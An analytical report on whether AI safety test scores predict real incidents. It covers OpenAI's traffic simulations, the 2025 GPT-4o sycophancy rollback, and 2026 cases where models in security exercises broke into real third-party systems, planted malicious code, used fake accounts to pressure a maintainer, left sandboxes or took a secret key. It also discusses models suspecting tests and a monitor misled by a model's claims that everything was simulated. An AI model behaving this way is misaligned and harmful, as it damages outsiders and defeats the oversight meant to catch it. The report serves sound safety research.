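Only OpenAI can run this method on its own users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute that anyone can download: WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free use of ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the misbehavior rates with the rates in OpenAI's production traffic.

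The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. About 95% were within a factor of 11. The correlation with production rates was 0.65, though the large differences between behaviors again raise this figure. For models compared on the same behavior, the average rank correlation was 0.57. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better. An outside auditor could use WildChat to spot a large problem but shouldn't rely on it to choose between two similar models.

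WildChat was far less accurate on six behaviors connected with AI agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other behaviors. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold they give for all eight kinds of misalignment, since six of the eight are agentic. A few extreme errors may account for much of the 37-fold difference. WildChat's weakness here is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled from it have at most two user messages, and hardly any involve an agent at work.

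They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 reviewed 10,000 replies from each model and flagged any behavior it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehavior such as deception or resisting oversight. For those 11 models, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

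This agreement is puzzling because WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chat, while Petri tests for rare, serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. A model's conduct in ordinary chat may reflect a general tendency that also affects how it behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as making things up or agreeing to too much, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about serious misbehavior.

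The second explanation should worry anyone who uses Petri's overall score as a measure of catastrophic risk. An easy way to test it would be to rank the models again on only the most serious behaviors that Petri records. Newer models may also do better on both measures, which would make the measures agree even if they had little else in common. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models. Switching to another judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

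### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has kept publishing forecasts but has not checked them as thoroughly. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, says that the simulation had since changed too much for a fair comparison of the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use. OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks in future.

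The April card predicted about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5, and the July card predicted 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. Most of this drop probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment, because the July card found no significant difference between the two models when it simulated both in the same way. Comparing two simulations, as the July card does, cancels out some of the method's errors. A release team can use the comparison to judge which model is likely to be worse, but the true rates remain uncertain.

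OpenAI has since focused more on simulating its own employees' use of coding agents. This is harder, because nobody wants an unreleased model to delete files or send messages on live systems, so a second AI model imitates the tools' responses. To check how realistic the simulation was, Williams and colleagues had a judge model pick the real session from a pair. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. Once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and records of past tool responses, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

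The July card contains an informal check of this version. OpenAI predicted from simulations that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. It then saw increases "of similar magnitude" in its employees' real use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 simulated coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. That is a 53% reduction, but with so few flags the true figure could be from about 30% to 70%. In one of the flagged Astra tasks, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

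Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Simulated coding work may therefore be losing the realism that simulated chat had with GPT-5.2. The comparison with the original sessions is rough, though, because they came from a mix of models. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That result is reassuring only if models that suspect a test usually say so in their output.

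The September card still reports Challenging Prompts scores, and its chapters on model safety and alignment contain no forecast for ChatGPT conversations. No other developer appears to have published a comparable check of its own tests.

### From flagged replies to harm

Even perfect forecasts would predict how often a grader flags replies in real use, not how often people are harmed. They also leave out OpenAI's other safeguards, some of which may block a bad reply before anyone reads it.

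Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. Suppose 2 of every 100,000 replies are harmful, and the grader catches both but also wrongly flags 20 harmless ones. The forecast and the production rate will both be 22 per 100,000, so the method will look perfect even though ten of every eleven flags are false. If the number of harmful replies then doubled, the measured rate would rise by only 9%. OpenAI says it validated its graders, but it acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that the one for fabricated facts has lower precision. Having people outside the company check a sample of replies would show how much this matters.

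The sample of conversations is also incomplete. Williams and colleagues had to leave out business accounts, other companies' software built on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and users who had refused to let OpenAI use their data. Someone planning a crime has good reason to choose a temporary chat, so the excluded conversations may well be worse than the rest. Each simulation also covers only one reply, in a conversation that the older model helped to shape. Like AILuminate, it can therefore miss harm that builds up over a long exchange.

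The most serious harms are probably too rare for the method to detect. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a model gave catastrophic help once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. The researchers recommend adversarial testing for such harms, but the predictive value of that kind of test is still mostly unknown.

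## Two sets of AI incidents compared with earlier test scores

OpenAI's forecasts concerned replies that a grader flagged. Some AI failures have happened in public, and we can compare these with the scores the developer had at the time. A score counts as a prediction only if someone had it before the event. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, disclosed that models had attacked real third parties during security tests.

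### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version praised people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

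Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests of skills such as math and coding, and of chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while.

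OpenAI relied on the good numbers despite the testers' unease, and a week later it called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test may have been misleading, because people often like flattery and a more flattering model can therefore get a better result. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and OpenAI uses the same kind of ratings to judge its A/B tests. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, much as a car salesman who asks customers for a 10 will tend to have a good Net Promoter Score. OpenAI's early assessment was that adding users' ratings had weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

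There was no sycophancy score that could have failed here, but good results on the other tests didn't rule out a serious fault. The expert testers did better, though it's hard to know how much better, because OpenAI doesn't report how often they feel that something is slightly off about an update that turns out fine. It had also released only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't report how many people were harmed or how often the model gave flattering replies.

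OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good.

### Break-ins during security tests

The 2026 incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks.

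Anthropic describes four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system but stopped its attack when it realized its target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after trying and failing to abandon its task.

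AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its technical report, which lists 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two exercises between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

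### What Anthropic had measured beforehand

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 on June 9, about seven weeks before AISI's incident. Anthropic's incidents took place in exercises it regularly runs before releasing a model, so the Mythos 5 break-in may have happened before it published the card. Only AISI's incident clearly came after published scores.

Those scores did not indicate the problem beforehand. Mythos 5 did about as well as an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on Anthropic's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behavior in earlier system cards, but it admits that its audits did not reveal how severe the problem was.

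Alignment tests had given a faint sign of Mythos 5's misbehavior. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, and only one practiced on tasks that reward accepting failure when the model meets a legitimate obstacle. The version without this practice did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks that leaving out the practice was a mistake and probably contributed to the misbehavior.

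As with GPT-4o, people's preference for the model outweighed a weak warning. Neither company has reported how many equally weak warnings preceded releases that went well, so nobody can tell whether acting on such warnings would be worth the delays.

Anthropic's auditing tool could find the problem. After the incidents, the company used it to create an exercise with no permitted solution on a simulated internet, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. Petri, a public version of the tool, produced overall scores that agreed closely with misbehavior rates in WildChat's ordinary conversations, but the tool's overall score covers only the situations that someone thought to include.

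Anthropic also rates the overall risk that a misaligned model will cause a catastrophe. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, raised this rating from very low to low because of the incidents. This increase came too late to predict the incidents. But none of them was a catastrophe, so they don't show that the earlier rating was wrong.

### Replays of the incidents

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why Mythos 5 attacked a real person. The AISI researchers restarted the model from just before the attack, this time on a simulated internet. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary of its progress. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real human with no connection to the exercise.

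When asked, Mythos 5 usually answered with about four edits that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. After they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 30%).

Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they had said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded, since only three models showed a clear gap when asked simply whether the maintainer was real.

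Many safety tests ask a model questions and grade its answers. Mythos 5 could have answered such a test correctly and then carried on with the attack. A score based on questions may therefore predict poorly what a model does in a long task, even if the judges grade every answer correctly.

Anthropic ran similar replays and found a different problem in Opus 4.7. The model identified the company as real but acted as if it had permission. In the unedited replays it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time, and extra evidence that the company was real barely changed this (67%). A banner stating that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 might therefore have passed a test of whether it respects explicit prohibitions but would probably have failed one of whether it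 checks for permission.

Newer models' results also depended on which incident they replayed. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay, while Mythos 5 declined in 23%. At a similar point in the research model's incident, Opus 5 almost never declined, while Mythos 5 declined in 38% of replays. These replays covered a single step and began with another model's actions, so they are a rough guide to what Opus 5 would do by itself. Still, safety tests built from each incident alone would have ranked the two models in opposite orders.

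### Tests built after the incidents

Anthropic and AISI have since tested several models on new scenarios based on the incidents. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a security exercise (Anthropic) | Attempt to leave a sandbox (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
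| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Mythos 5 did worst of these four models on every test. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did something severely harmful in a third of Anthropic's runs but almost never attempted an attack in AISI's. The rates differ partly because Anthropic also counts acts other than attacks, such as faking an identity. Anthropic's automated auditor also tries to provoke bad behavior, so Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates at face value.

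Even these tests, designed with the incidents in mind, don't neatly separate the models that caused incidents from the rest. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox in 70% of runs, more than Mythos 5, yet it was not involved in any of the four incidents. Anthropic also scored how readily models explain away inconvenient evidence, which it called biased reasoning, from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, better than most of the older models, which averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. The older models may have lacked the skill to break into anything or may never have faced the same situation.

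Another comparison appeared when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The 39% figure seems to have been first published that month, more than three months after Anthropic and AISI disclosed the break-ins, so it can't count as a prediction of them. At most, it fits what people already knew about Mythos 5.

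The rates probably come from Siren, a new test that gives models routine tasks and leaves something useful outside the sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but go on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones. If Siren is the source, Mythos 5.2 may reach outside the sandbox more often than its 3.1% rate suggests. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the models, made them reach outside up to 96% less often. A company's own setup may therefore matter as much as which recent model it buys.

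### Models that suspect a test

The newer models may have low rates because they are safer, or only because they are better at recognizing a test. In its reasoning on AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Later Claude models did so much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

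This problem has grown. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which checks a model's internal activity for signs that suspicion of a test influenced a particular choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behavior. The criticism is fair, because a buyer who reads that Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in 3.1% of scenarios can't tell how much higher the rate would be if the model suspected nothing.

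Suspicion can also make a score look too bad. A model may see no harm in attacking an internet it thinks is fake, even though it has a reason to behave when it thinks someone is checking its alignment. In every run of Anthropic's new security exercise in which a model did something severely harmful, it had described the situation as fake in some way. The situation really was fake, so the 82% for Mythos 5 may overstate what it would do on the real internet. The 32% that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored on AISI's test may be an overstatement for the same reason, since the model usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. But Mythos 5 also described its surroundings as simulated when it attacked real systems, so testers can't dismiss such results.

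### Few events and unknown exposure

Five incidents, one of them involving many runs, are too few to validate a score. Anthropic's new security exercise and AISI's scenarios each covered eight models, and both ranked Mythos 5 last. A test unrelated to real behavior would rank Mythos 5 last one time in eight. These tests were more likely to do so because their designers already knew what Mythos 5 had done, and a model that caused an incident will probably fail a test that imitates it.

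The useful denominator for an incident rate would be the number of runs in which a model was stuck, had access to the outside and could have attacked someone. Neither Anthropic nor AISI has published that number. Anthropic found its first three incidents in six of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have gained internet access, or about 1 run in 23,500. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 1 run in 5, a rate nearly 5,000 times as high. The two figures cover different models and different acts, but much of the gap probably comes from which runs were counted. In most of Anthropic's runs, the model may never have found a way online or had a reason to look for one.

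The count of incidents may be incomplete too. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had selected. It found no other incidents as serious as the four. But when it tested one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Monitors like this one could therefore miss the incidents in which a model's reasoning is most convincing.

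In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, saying the models had believed their targets were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation and attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. A researcher classifying them in August might have left them out of a study of misaligned behavior. Most of the published analysis also comes from organizations that were involved, though METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, is conducting independent reviews.

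The settings were also unusual. The prompts asked the models to attack something, the safeguards were off, and Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use and calculates that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked its first three incidents. If that is right, the incidents reveal little about the product most customers use. They are more relevant to AI developers and testing institutes, which often run models without safeguards.

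### Scores that future incidents could test

The scores published in late 2026 could still be tested as predictions of future incidents. The security company Gray Swan released a useful set in early December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

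These scores vary widely, so range restriction is less likely to hide a real relationship here than among cars, nearly all of which have four or five stars. If the tracker measures something that matters in real use, Gemini 3.8 Flash should cause far more trouble per task than GPT-6.2 Astra. But cheating on a test task is not the same as harming someone, and customers may use a cheap, fast model for different work than an expensive one. There may also be little time to collect incidents, since Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after ten weeks.

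## How to design a study linking safety scores to incidents

A study linking safety scores to incidents would record each model's score before release, count incidents in real use, and adjust for how much people used each model. It would need more than a handful of incidents to validate a score.

One could study coding agents, for example, which are AI models that write and change software for a customer and sometimes delete things they shouldn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) mentions an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Suppose a benchmark measures how often an agent oversteps its permissions in test tasks, so that a higher score is worse. The study would test whether agents with higher scores later delete more of their customers' data without permission.

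### Decisions to make before release

The researchers first specify exactly which score they will test. Khan and Hadfield-Menell conclude that safety scores are "protocol-dependent measurements rather than intrinsic properties of a model," so a result such as "12% on the permissions test" needs to be recorded with the prompts, the judge and its instructions, and the threshold for a violation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, also recommends recording the exact model version, the date of access and any hidden instructions. Filing all this in a public registry before launch prevents anyone from later picking whichever benchmark happened to predict incidents.

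Researchers then define an incident. Wei and Heim count near misses as well as actual harm, but add that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The study needs a narrower definition that two people working separately would apply in the same way. It could count a harm event when an agent permanently destroys data that the customer had not told it to change, and a near miss when the agent deletes such data but the customer can restore it from a backup. The people who classify events shouldn't know which model was involved, because they may judge a model more harshly if they know it scored badly.

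Exposure should be the number of tasks in which the agent could have deleted something important. For example, suppose agents A and B each complete a million tasks. A has permission to delete data in 100,000 of them and wrongly does so 20 times. B has permission in 500,000 and wrongly deletes data 60 times. B's incident rate across all tasks is three times A's, but per 100,000 tasks with permission, A has 20 incidents and B has 12.

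The researchers also have to choose a unit of analysis. A model is the trained system, a product is the model with its developer's instructions, tools and filters, and a deployment is the product as one customer has set it up. Incidents happen in deployments, but a score usually applies to a model. A study of 1,000 deployments of one model has only one score, so it can't show whether scores predict incidents. The best compromise is to record incidents by deployment, score each version of a product separately, and start a new record whenever the version changes.

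Finally, the researchers freeze the analysis. A suitable statistical model is

$$\ln(\text{expected incidents}_i) = \ln(\text{exposure}_i) + \alpha + \beta \times \text{score}_i + u_i$$

Here α sets the overall level, β is the effect of the score, and *u* stands for lasting differences between models that the score doesn't capture. If the score is measured in standard deviations, each increase of one standard deviation multiplies the incident rate by *e*^β. The plan should also state how long the study will run and what result would count as failure, because results can change as researchers revise their work. OpenAI's comparison of two forecasting methods, for example, produced three different p-values as the team improved and corrected its forecasts.

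### The naive forecast

A safety score is useful only if it predicts incidents better than people could without it. The simplest prediction is that a new version will have the same incident rate as the version it replaces, and OpenAI's simulation failed to beat that prediction for GPT-5.4. The study should also predict incidents from a general capability score, to check whether the safety score adds any information.

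If a forecast expects μ incidents and *k* happen, a suitable penalty is

$$\mu - k \ln \mu$$

Suppose the old version had 12 incidents, the score-based forecast for the new one is 8, and the new one has 9 with the same exposure. The penalty is −10.4 for the naive forecast of 12 and −10.7 for the score-based forecast, which therefore has the slightly lower, and so better, penalty. One such result is weak evidence, because 9 incidents would be unsurprising under either forecast. The researchers would need to add up the penalties over many models.

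### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI reports that the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and that the totals for past years keep changing. The database has no figures on how much people use AI, so the 55% rise doesn't show that AI became more dangerous. If AI use doubled from 2024 to 2025, incidents per use fell by about 22%.

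Human editors check each submission to the database, which improves the quality of the records, but coverage favors English-language media and highly visible incidents. This bias could reverse a study's result. Suppose a famous agent and an obscure one each destroy data 100 times in the same number of tasks, and journalists report 1 in 10 of the famous agent's cases but only 1 in 50 of the obscure agent's. The database will show 10 incidents for the famous agent and 2 for the obscure one. If the famous agent also has the better safety score, better scores will seem to be associated with more incidents.

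Some incidents may also be impossible to link to any score because the description doesn't name the AI system. Stanford HAI describes three incidents from 2025 but names the system in only one, in which xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts. The other two are a set of counterfeit shopping websites and a romance scam that used fake videos of a Chinese actor. Wei and Heim write that public incident databases often lack the information people need to learn from what happened.

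The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects reports of AI incidents from news in many languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The wider coverage helps, but the monitor still misses incidents that journalists don't report.

Surveys can find incidents that never make the news. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organizations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Unlike incident databases, a survey has a known denominator, the number of organizations asked. It would be more useful for validating scores if organizations also reported which models they used and how much they used them.

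### Insurance claims and developers' logs

Insurance claims could be good outcome data because insurers check that each loss happened, know what it cost, and know how many customers they cover. The Swedish insurer Folksam's car ratings, which researchers compared with Euro NCAP's stars, show that insurers' records can be useful for this.

But many American insurers are trying to avoid covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages. Insurers don't pay for excluded losses, so a drop in claims might only mean that fewer policies cover AI. Policies that do cover it could still supply data if insurers recorded the model version and the amount of use.

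Developers' logs are the best source for most purposes, since they can show which version ran, what it did and how often. But they don't always show harm. A log may record that an agent deleted a folder but not that the customer lost a year's work, so researchers would need to combine it with the customer's records. Developers also control access to the logs and have a reason not to publish bad results. An outside auditor could run the registered analysis inside the company and publish only the rates, which would also protect users' privacy.

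### What the new laws collect

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents," which both laws define in the same way (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). These incidents include death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer also counts, even if it harms nobody, when the deception gets around the developer's controls and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

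| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved the developer's internal use | Same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
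| Others who may see reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies |
| Summary without names | Yearly from January 2027, to the Legislature and governor | Yearly from January 2028, to the governor and legislative leaders |

Both laws also require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's rules take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

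These reports will be of little use for validating scores. The threshold is so high that an agent could delete all of a company's code without triggering a report. The break-ins of 2026 probably wouldn't qualify either, since they apparently injured nobody and the models were not deceiving their own developer. Neither law requires a report to include how much the model was used, and both exempt the reports from public-records requests.

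The laws do help with the other half of the study. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, which will leave a dated record of what they claimed beforehand. State officials can see both the claims and the incidents, and could compare them if enough incidents occurred. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, argues that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Asking for the model version and the amount of use would be an easy first step.

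Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers to report "serious incidents" to national regulators, according to Wei and Heim. Outside researchers could use these reports only if the regulators shared them.

### How many incidents and models the study needs

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold rise in the incident rate for each standard deviation of the score. If the score and the incident rate are unrelated, they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. The 80% and 5% correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the standard bell curve, and (0.84 + 1.96)² = 7.84.

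If the score explains every lasting difference between models, only luck in the incident counts gets in the way, and the total number of incidents needed is about

$$\frac{7.84}{(\ln 1.5)^2} \approx 48$$

The AI Incident Database collected that many about every seven weeks in 2025.

But no score will explain every difference. Agents also vary in how well they read instructions or notice mistakes, and in other ways that a permissions test misses. Suppose the logarithms of the models' incident rates still vary with a standard deviation of 1 after accounting for the score. A model one standard deviation above the average would then have 2.7 times the typical rate for its score. If each model has *m* incidents, the number of models needed is about

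$$n = \frac{7.84\,(1 + 1/m)}{(\ln 1.5)^2}$$

With 10 incidents per model, the study needs 53 models and 530 incidents in total. With 100 incidents per model, it still needs 49 models, so beyond about 10 incidents per model, adding models helps much more than collecting more incidents for each one.

| Rise in incident rate per standard deviation of score | Incidents needed if the score explains all lasting differences | Models needed if it doesn't, with 10 incidents each |
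|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 158 | 174 |
| 1.5-fold | 48 | 53 |
| 2-fold | 17 | 18 |

These figures are approximate and slightly optimistic when the number of models is small. They also depend heavily on the assumed variation between models. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, 17 models would be enough to detect a 1.5-fold rise. Nobody knows the standard deviation for coding agents, so a small pilot study should estimate it first.

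The models also have to be independent. If each developer contributes five versions with nearly the same scores and incident rates, 53 models provide little more information than 11. Observing enough rare incidents also requires many tasks. If an agent wrongly deletes data once in 100,000 relevant tasks, the study needs about a million such tasks per model to record around ten deletions, or 53 million tasks in all.

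### When all the scores are similar

Developers try to release only models that pass their tests, so the models on the market may have a narrow range of scores. This range restriction weakens the correlation between scores and incidents. If *r* is the correlation across all models and *u* is the spread of scores in the study divided by the full spread, the correlation in the study is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

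Halving the spread of scores among the models studied lowers a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.28 and raises the number of models needed to detect it from about 29 to about 100. An unreliable score, such as one that depends heavily on the choice of judge, would weaken the correlation further.

The formula assumes that incident rates change linearly with the score, with equal scatter throughout. If so, a narrow range of scores makes the slope β harder to estimate but doesn't shrink it on average. The study should therefore report the slope, which is the change in incident rate per point of score, as well as the correlation. It should also include some older and weaker models, if people use them for similar work.

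### Other explanations for a link, or for no link

Careful customers may choose models with good scores. A bank might pick the agent with the best permissions score and also keep backups and have an engineer approve every deletion. It would have few incidents whichever agent it used, and customers like this would make the score look more predictive than it is. The study can reduce this problem by comparing agents that do similar work with similar permissions, but it can't measure everything that makes a customer careful.

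Safeguards can make a predictive score look wrong. A developer that sees a bad score may make its agent ask for confirmation before deleting anything, and the agent will then have few incidents despite the score. Patching distorts the evidence on CVSS in the same way. Researchers can test the product again with its safeguards on, or count the deletions that the safeguards stopped, which show what the agent would have done without them. The study should report results both with and without safeguards, because buyers care about the protected product and the developer needs to know about the underlying model.

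If a developer withholds models purely because of their scores, the range of scores narrows, as described above. A less obvious problem arises if it releases badly scoring models only when experienced testers have found them careful. The badly scoring models on sale will then be unusually careful for their scores, so the score will seem to predict less than it does. To avoid this, developers could register the scores of every model they test and run the withheld ones in simulations, though simulations are weaker evidence than real use.

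Models also change after release. If a developer fixes an agent after an incident, researchers should count the weeks after the fix separately, because the fixed agent is a different product. This leaves little time to collect data on some models. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks, and a model with that lifespan would need 100,000 relevant tasks a week to reach a million.

### Three possible designs

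A cohort study follows every model from its release and counts its incidents. This design is the most useful to a regulator because it produces actual incident rates across the market. But it requires exposure figures from every developer, which developers don't routinely publish, so it will probably remain infeasible unless a regulator demands the data.

A matched case-control study, like the one that tested CVSS, starts from the incidents. For each wrongful deletion, the researchers could draw four ordinary tasks from the same week, with similar customers and permissions, and check whether the agents in the incidents had worse scores than those in the ordinary tasks. They wouldn't need to know total use, because the ordinary tasks sample it. The 48 incidents needed in the simplest calculation rise to 60 with four controls per incident, or 96 with one. The researchers must pick the controls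 without looking at the scores, and they still need access to somebody's logs. The number of independent models limits this design too.

In a within-company study, a company that uses several agents assigns each task to one of them at random. Every agent then gets the same mix of customers, permissions and safeguards, which removes most of the confounding by use. Studies of two-car crashes similarly compare drivers in the same collision. The main weakness is the small number of agents. With eight agents, a correlation between scores and incidents must exceed 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pooling data from ten companies that all use the same eight agents would add incidents and settings, but the study would still have only eight scores.

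The within-company study is the most feasible now, because one company can collect all the data and many software companies already run randomized comparisons of their products. The company should keep backups throughout, so that most wrongful deletions become near misses. This design would also integrate safety benchmarks with real deployments and make communication between academics and companies more open, both of which Li and colleagues argue for based on their interviews with benchmark developers. The company could add each new agent as it came out, but at 15 sufficiently different agents a year, reaching 53 would take about three and a half years.

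### Estimating risk without incident records

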